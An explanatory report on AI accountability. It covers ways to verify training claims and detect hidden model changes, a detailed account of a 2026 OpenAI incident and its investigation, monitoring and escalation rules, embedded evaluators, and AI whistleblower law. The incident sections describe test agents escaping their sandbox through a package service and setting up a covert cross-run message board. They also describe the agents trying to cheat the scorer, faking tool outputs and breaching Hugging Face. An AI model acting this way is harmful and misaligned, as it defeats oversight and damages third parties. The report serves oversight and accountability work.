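A developer may claim in the log that a certain dataset and training procedure produced a certain model. Repeating the training to check this is expensive and may not give the same weights. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same training with different random starting values end with different, equally valid weights. Even with the same starting values, the weights may differ slightly, because fast chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order.

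Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer gives the verifier a series of checkpoints, a list of the data used between them and details such as the state of the training software. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so the verifier checks a sample.

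The verifier has to accept small differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to forge a proof, and later researchers found several attacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) responded with proof-of-training-data, a broader term for any method a developer can use to convince a verifier of the data behind a model. The developer commits to the random seed before training. Because a model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just seen, the verifier also checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the right data. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

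*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't work if the developer can't know all the data before training. It therefore can't be used for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

In 2023, Shavit proposed monitoring large training runs by having chips log their own activity for inspectors to analyse later. This would help most with runs that a company never declared. Kimpson and colleagues object that inspectors would have to trust hardware under the company's control.

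By 2026 researchers had made the checks much cheaper, though not at frontier scale. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, produce a signed certificate during training. (They call it a witness, but it is a record rather than an outside party.) For every update to the weights, the certificate includes a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. To make a fingerprint, the software multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed, narrower table Q and hashes the result:

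fingerprint = H(θQ)

The software also recomputes a random sample of updates. If it checks 1 per cent of them, a developer who makes *k* false updates that the fingerprints don't reveal has a probability of about 0.99^*k* of escaping detection. That is 37 per cent for 100 false updates but less than 1 per cent for 500. A single false update would almost certainly get through, so the method is better at catching a changed dataset than at catching a brief intervention.

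Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 19% longer than usual. The same slowdown would add about 11 days to a 60-day run. They also found that Choi and colleagues' method often missed undeclared data that a developer added to the declared data. An important weakness of the fast version is that its checking software runs on the developer's own computers. The researchers assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this software, but a frontier developer with skilled engineers might be able to.

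Other recent proposals also tolerate small numerical differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning into blocks that a customer can recompute separately inside protected hardware. *OVIG* compares gradients and accepts small differences. *SciCheck* requires the developer to post the dataset and procedure beforehand, then uses a separate model to check whether the training snapshots look genuine. Because this check is statistical, it rejects some honest runs and accepts some dishonest ones.

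A zero-knowledge proof would offer more certainty, because it lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often random and far more complex. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a model with a trillion weights could take about a day, and training needs many thousands of updates.

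None of these methods would expose the April test. They can show how a developer made the model it presents, but they don't reveal other models or tests that it left out of the log.

### Can a company hide changes after release?

Nagaraj's August 2026 paper concerns models that keep learning from customers after release. A company that has to pause such a model for review after each significant change has a reason to hide the changes. He considers six general ways to hide them and finds a specific countermeasure for four of them.

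The most practical countermeasure doesn't use the company's log at all. An auditor keeps a secret set of questions *x_i* and records how likely the approved model is to give each possible answer. Later the auditor asks the same questions again and adds up the differences:

T = Σ_i D_KL(p_0(· | *x_i*) ‖ p_t(· | *x_i*))

Here p_0 and p_t are the answer probabilities at approval and at time *t*. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero if they are identical. The questions must stay secret, because a company that knew them could preserve the model's answers to them while changing the model in other ways.

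Nagaraj then proves that no such test can detect every change. A model's answers vary smoothly with its weights, so for any detection threshold above zero, some small enough change in the weights will alter the answers by less than that threshold. The theorem is correct but rather weak, because it doesn't show how large a hidden change could be or whether it could make the model dangerous.

His attempt to measure the largest hidden change also fails. He defines it as the largest change in the weights that stays below the threshold, and suggests using its size to decide how often to inspect the model directly. But in the type of model he studies, adding the same numbers to the weights for every possible answer does not change the outputs, however large the numbers are. The largest undetectable change is therefore infinite, and his formula would never trigger an inspection.

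The experiments are also very small. Nagaraj used a model with 24 weights and 80 test inputs, and his simulated company followed fixed strategies instead of searching for better ones. He acknowledges both limits, and presents his main recommendation as a design principle rather than a theorem. He recommends combining continuous reports with periodic direct inspection, which is sensible even without the mathematics.

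The secret questions could also be useful for ordinary models. A regulator could ask the tested model and the released product the same questions. A large difference in their answers would suggest that the company had released a different checkpoint or removed a filter. The regulator would need access to the answer probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them, and would have to allow for harmless changes such as compression.

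## Reading the log and acting on it

A complete and accurate log can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time, has the authority to stop the work and knows when to use that authority. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had detailed records of its AI agents escaping from their test environment, and some of its staff had seen warning signs. The agents still broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only a week after the attack ended.

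### Who should read the log, and how much of it?

A developer needs to review its log both continuously and after something goes wrong. Continuous review can stop harm before it happens, but software has to do most of the reading and will miss problems that nobody designed it to detect. Investigators who start after an incident know what to look for and can be much more thorough, but by then the harm has happened.

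Company staff are the only readers likely to see an alert within minutes and be able to stop a run, but they work for managers who want the results of that run. A board committee can overrule those managers, but it can't respond to an alert within minutes, so it is more useful for checking how staff dealt with earlier alerts.

Contracted evaluators bring specialist skill and some independence, but the company decides what they see and whether to invite them back. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties, but it will often arrive late, as the annual audits in Illinois would, and it may never hear of the problem. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

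Outside readers can have full access, on-site access or redacted extracts. With full access, an evaluator can search the company's systems much as an employee would and follow a lead without asking permission. With on-site access, the evaluator reads sensitive records on the premises and takes no copies away. Extracts protect secrets best, but the reader has to trust the company's selection. An inclusion proof would show that an extract came from the log, but the company could still have left out relevant entries.

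Someone also has to decide what the evaluator may publish. The company could use the final word to remove embarrassing findings along with trade secrets, but if the evaluator has it, a mistake could reveal information useful to a rival. A compromise is to allow redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, and to let the evaluator say publicly whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

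The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had to work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from other agents, but could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents found ways to use this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, as agents in earlier training runs had done.

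The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time | OpenAI's report mentions no decision |
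| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Artifactory had crashed; it contained an unauthorised user and plug-ins that could run commands | Incident responders | They took the service offline, preserved its storage and fixed the known flaws; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
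| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | OpenAI took no action; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had breached its systems | OpenAI staff | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
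| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Security responders | They investigated and soon stopped the evaluation |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored elsewhere contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's investigators, then Hugging Face | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face; it told the public the next day |

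The breach came 46 days after the first escape and 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

The machine records were precise enough for OpenAI to later date the first escape to 18:24 UTC on 26 May, and the first release of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 on 11 July. But for much of this period nobody was reading them. OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' written reasoning had mostly covered internal coding work instead of research runs like these.

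Information also did not reach the people who could have used it. One team had seen message-board activity in May, and the staff who responded on 27 June also knew about a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the service and let the evaluations resume, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

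The decision of 27 June is easier to condemn in hindsight, because a network scan might not have looked alarming during ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack software. But the responders had also found agents communicating across runs that should have been isolated, and no ExploitGym task required that communication. It would help to know whether the responders had heard about the escape in May, what they thought they would lose by stopping the run, and whether they had the authority to stop it themselves.

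OpenAI's report answers none of these questions. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees' reasoning. A short decision record from 27 June, with a name, a reason and any dissent, could have supplied some of the missing reasoning. OpenAI may have such a record, but the public can't learn from it.

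The final discovery was partly due to chance. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's records. Investigators had not identified the attacker from either company's log alone, but the two logs matched when they compared them.

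### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then investigated the agents' behaviour. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July. It asked them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

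OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the escape in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, as was OpenAI's own investigation. So although the alert of 27 June falls within the dates, METR did not assess whether staff should have stopped the evaluation.

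Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited written reasoning. The investigators could ask for more data and question nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

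The repeat visits mattered because the first set of data, about 285 transcripts, was only a selection that OpenAI had made by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set led the investigators to expand and revise their report significantly. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project, but on the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

They also checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Individual transcripts had gaps, so the data covered only a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. Any auditor with two separately kept records could use the same method.

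The investigators were less sure that the records were true. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked results from the agents' tools. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be right, because a log can accurately record a faked result.

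The copy of the message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered old messages but can't exclude it. If an outside witness had held a daily hash of that storage, investigators could have checked whether anything written before the 19th had been changed.

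Another limit was the amount of text, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, the whole set contained about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident it would have caught any lies.

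METR needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that block cybersecurity requests before it could use the model. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model for its forensic analysis after the guardrails on proprietary models blocked its requests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Outside investigators may need a suitable model, and permission to use it, as much as they need the log.

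OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts of the models' unedited reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to OpenAI. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions. METR said that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted it.

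METR discloses a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with developers and does not want to deter them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### When must staff stop the work?

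After the breach, OpenAI announced new escalation rules, which specify who must hear about a problem and what they must do. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to research runs. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. At any hour, the most severe alerts page someone who is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building software to stop an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

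The most important change is that an evaluation now stops by default unless responders can show that the alert was false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules it would have stopped, because they had already confirmed that the alert was real, but only if the alert had counted as severe enough to page them. When it published its report, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour belongs at which level of severity and who may decide to pause or restart work.

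A developer could log each alert and response the same way as a release decision, and link each entry to earlier alerts about the same system. With such a link, the people who responded on 27 June would have seen the report from May.

OpenAI also claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It did not explain how it reached this figure. The natural way to test such a claim is to run the new monitor over old records. OpenAI did this with a different safeguard, a model that reviews an agent's actions when they need special permissions. In preliminary tests on some runs from the incident, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

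A replay can prove that the old records contained enough evidence of the attack and that the new monitor recognises it. It can't prove that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack, especially if engineers adjusted the monitor after studying this one. It also can't show how agents would behave if they knew about the monitor and tried to evade it.

The number of false alarms matters just as much. Küsters points out that spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is very different from raising useful alerts across millions. If a monitor read a million runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take more than 60 people a full working day, and those people would probably start to dismiss the alarms. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate with its claim.

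A more convincing replay would use a monitor that nobody had adjusted to fit the incident. Engineers would run it on all the company's records from May to July, including ordinary runs, and report every alarm. Even then, the replay would test only the software. OpenAI's staff had a real alert 14 days before the breach, so another alert one day before it would have helped only if they had acted differently. An unannounced drill would better test how staff respond, by sending the on-call team a realistic alert and seeing whether they pause the run.

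### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had seen confidential material before the breach. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it had both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The newer arrangements put evaluators inside the company, in some cases for months.

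| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, investigation of the breach | Three people from METR and Redwood, six days in July and August | Transcripts, message-board records, interviews; more data on request | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could say whether this mattered |
| OpenAI, pilot review of monitoring | One person each from METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
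| Anthropic, announced in October | Six people from METR | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; redactions only in limited categories, which METR may describe and dispute |
| OpenAI, announced in November | Apollo Research: six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

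OpenAI's pilot gave METR and Redwood a closer look at its systems than the investigation of the breach did, but less freedom to report on them. They wrote 61 pages for OpenAI and published only a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so readers cannot judge how much the summary leaves out. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

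Anthropic's terms are much better for outsiders. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's team has company computers, office space and the right to publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent examiners that regulators place in large banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

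The information that Anthropic may redact includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, meaning the design of the network. The case for protecting architecture is strong, because a rival could copy a good design without paying for the experiments that led to it. METR works with several competing developers, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals. Most questions about records and response, such as why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue, don't require those details.

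Architecture matters to some safety questions. OpenAI's new monitors depend on reading a model's reasoning as text, so they would be less useful if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without text. An evaluator would need to know about such a change even if the public never learned the details. It therefore makes sense to let evaluators see the architecture and say whether it affects their conclusions, but forbid them to publish it. If a company withheld the architecture from evaluators, they would have to trust its monitoring without knowing whether it could work.

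OpenAI's November programme includes four organisations, each with a specific subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms do not fulfil that promise.

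The restrictions on talking to staff are the main reason. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such arrangements yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

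If an employee who is not on that list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with the employee. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These rules reduce the risk that Apollo will publish a rumour or a trade secret. But if the tester in the invented case was not on the list and wanted to tell Apollo about the April run, OpenAI would learn that she had come forward before Apollo could hear her account.

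## Which reports by AI employees the law protects

Suppose the company in the invented case fires the tester for reporting the April run. Whether it has broken the law depends on where she works, her job, what she reported and to whom. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as the think tank LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has instead protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food production, and reports on particular subjects, such as workplace safety. California's laws matter most for AI employees because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

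The main laws, and a federal bill that Congress has not passed, differ on four points:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | What they must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation |
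| California SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes managing the most serious risks | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or breach |
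| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors and contractors' staff | An actual or likely infringement of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers, such as agency staff | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, or a cover-up of any of these | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator; others under stricter conditions | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show this and that reporting it is in the public interest; for a regulator, also that it is substantially true |
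| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a serious danger that the company has not dealt with properly, or a security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act | Reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these categories |

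### California's general law

Section 1102.5 works well for an employee who reports illegal conduct. She doesn't have to prove the violation, or even be right about it, if she had reasonable cause to believe it happened. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the violation. This would help the tester if she complained to her manager, who knew about the April run. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

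The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it doesn't cover the many dangers from AI that break no law, a gap that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained about. In LawAI's example, a company releases a model that its own tests show can greatly help someone make a biological weapon. If the release is lawful, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who warns the government.

Employees at OpenAI may have faced a similar problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, to keep releases on schedule. Weak oversight is not illegal in itself, so Section 1102.5 would protect such a warning only if the employee reasonably believed the company was also breaking some law.

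There is a case for this limit. Illegality gives courts a fairly clear test, whereas colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A company might also fear that it could never dismiss an employee who objected to every launch. But legislators have accepted this difficulty elsewhere. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, notes that workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clearer protection than an AI employee who identifies a dangerous system. (Smulison writes for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the federal bill.)

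Some states' general whistleblower laws already cover dangers that break no law. Illinois protects any employee who has a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar rule but requires the belief to be reasonable. An AI engineer in Chicago may therefore have better protection for some reports than one in San Francisco. California courts can protect an employee whose dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will.

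### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 partly closes the gap by protecting some employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. They must work for a frontier developer and be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester in the invented case would almost certainly qualify. An engineer who keeps the chips running probably would not, even if she learned of the same danger.

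The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
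- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

LawAI criticised an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 people, for leaving out the danger of a model that gives terrorists extremely effective help with conventional explosives. The final version lowered the threshold to 50 people but still doesn't cover that danger. It probably also doesn't cover a chatbot that worsens the delusions of many vulnerable users, because the harm would not take any of the three listed forms.

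SB 53 also indirectly helps employees who don't work on safety. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule violates state law, so any employee in California can report it under section 1102.5. If the engineer learns that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, section 1102.5 protects her report even though SB 53's own whistleblower sections do not.

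The wording of the framework therefore affects employees as well as auditors. Any employee can recognise and report a breach if the company has promised a particular test at a particular threshold. With a promise of only "appropriate testing", an employee would find it much harder to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers at frontier developers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

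### The EU and the UK

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the Act only if the conduct also fell within another area it covered, such as product safety or data protection.

Like section 1102.5, the Directive generally protects only reports of infringements. But the AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A decision to release such a model with plainly inadequate safeguards could itself breach that duty, so fewer dangerous decisions are lawful. The Directive also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them.

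A whistleblower in the EU may report to a public authority without telling the company first. She may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. But the Directive operates through each member state's law, so an employee fired in San Francisco by a Californian company probably couldn't use it.

UK law more directly covers dangers that break no law. A worker may report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if only one person is at risk. Knowing where to report is harder, because the UK has no general AI regulator. A worker who wants to go outside the company has to find a listed regulator whose remit covers the danger.

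### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, which has the same ban on retaliation. The bill would protect employees nationwide, whether or not they work on safety. It would apply to any business that pays someone for work, so hospitals and banks that use AI would have to comply, as would companies that develop it.

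The bill would protect reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI at or beyond the state of the art. The bill would therefore protect an employee who reported poorly secured model weights before anyone had stolen them.

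In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin says the bill requires employees to report in good faith, but not to prove that a company broke the law. The bill's text is a little stricter, because the employee's belief must also be reasonable.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July 2026 analysis for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. They mainly object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. In the invented case, the company could point to its biology filter and argue that it had responded appropriately.

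This objection is somewhat overstated. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so a token response would not automatically defeat her claim. But courts would probably take years to settle what counts as an appropriate response, and until then employees would not know whether their reports were protected. The federal law for government employees protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" regardless of how anyone responded to it, and Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to do the same.

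They also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, although states have written most of the rules for frontier developers. This part of the bill would not protect a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53, though section 1102.5 would still protect her in California. This gap would matter less if Congress replaced the state rules with federal ones.

Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to protect people who help a colleague make a report and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. They also want it to forbid retaliation through an employee's immigration status, since a foreign researcher who loses her job may lose her right to stay in the country.

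LawAI similarly advises legislators to protect reports of serious but lawful dangers, set up a formal process for receiving them, and consider whether to ban contracts that waive the protection. The bill would protect such reports and ban such waivers, but it doesn't create or name an office to receive the reports.

### What happened in the Senate

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman supporting the bill.

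In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

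As of early December, there is no sign that either chamber has passed the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law by then. Lau and colleagues report in their November roundup that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. The change of control won't necessarily hurt the bill's chances, because it had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors in the Senate.

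### Three people who might report

The differences between these laws are easier to see with particular people:

- The safety researcher is the tester from the invented case. She reports that the company changed the questions after a bad result, and that she thinks the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.
- The evaluator works for an outside organisation that tests the model under an agreement with the developer. He reports that the developer misled the public by publishing only his favourable results.
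- The engineer builds products for the developer and has no safety role. She reports a lawful plan to release a model that gives expert help with conventional explosives.

We assume that each employee works where the relevant law applies, reports to an authority listed in that law, and honestly and reasonably believes what they say.

| Law | Safety researcher | Contracted evaluator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
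| Section 1102.5 | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company broke a law, for example by departing from its framework | Probably, but only against his own employer | No, because the plan breaks no law |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic, or if she reasonably believes that the company breached SB 53 | No, because he does not work for the developer | No, because of both her job and the type of danger |
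| EU Directive | Yes, if the conduct may infringe the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | No, if the plan is consistent with the AI Act's rules and their purpose |
| UK law | Yes | Yes against his own employer; uncertain against the developer | Yes, because the plan endangers people's safety |
| Federal bill | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company's response was inadequate | Only against his own employer, and only if the conduct is an AI violation | Yes, on the same condition as the researcher |

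The engineer would gain most from the federal bill, since neither California law protects her report. She may well be the first to notice the danger, because a safety team can assess only the plans it hears about.

The evaluator has the weakest protection in the US. He might have a claim if his own employer fired him for the report, but the developer could cancel the agreement or deny him further access to its models. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators are well placed to notice when a developer reports results selectively or designs a test to understate a model's ability. They want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A freelance evaluator whom the developer pays directly would already count as an independent contractor under the bill.

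Congress has made a similar mistake before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds, protects employees who report fraud at public companies. Grassley and another senator who had written its whistleblower section later complained that the Department of Labor read it too narrowly. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases ended in dismissal, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees. If Congress leaves the definition as it is, AI evaluators might likewise wait years for the courts to decide whether it covers them.

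In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 on certifying evaluators and AB 1405 on registering auditors. But registration doesn't make an auditor the developer's employee, so it doesn't give the auditor SB 53's whistleblower protections.

### Trade secrets and going public

Employers' most serious objection to broad whistleblower laws is that they could expose trade secrets, information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret. LawAI accepts much of this objection. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. An employee who publicly described a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

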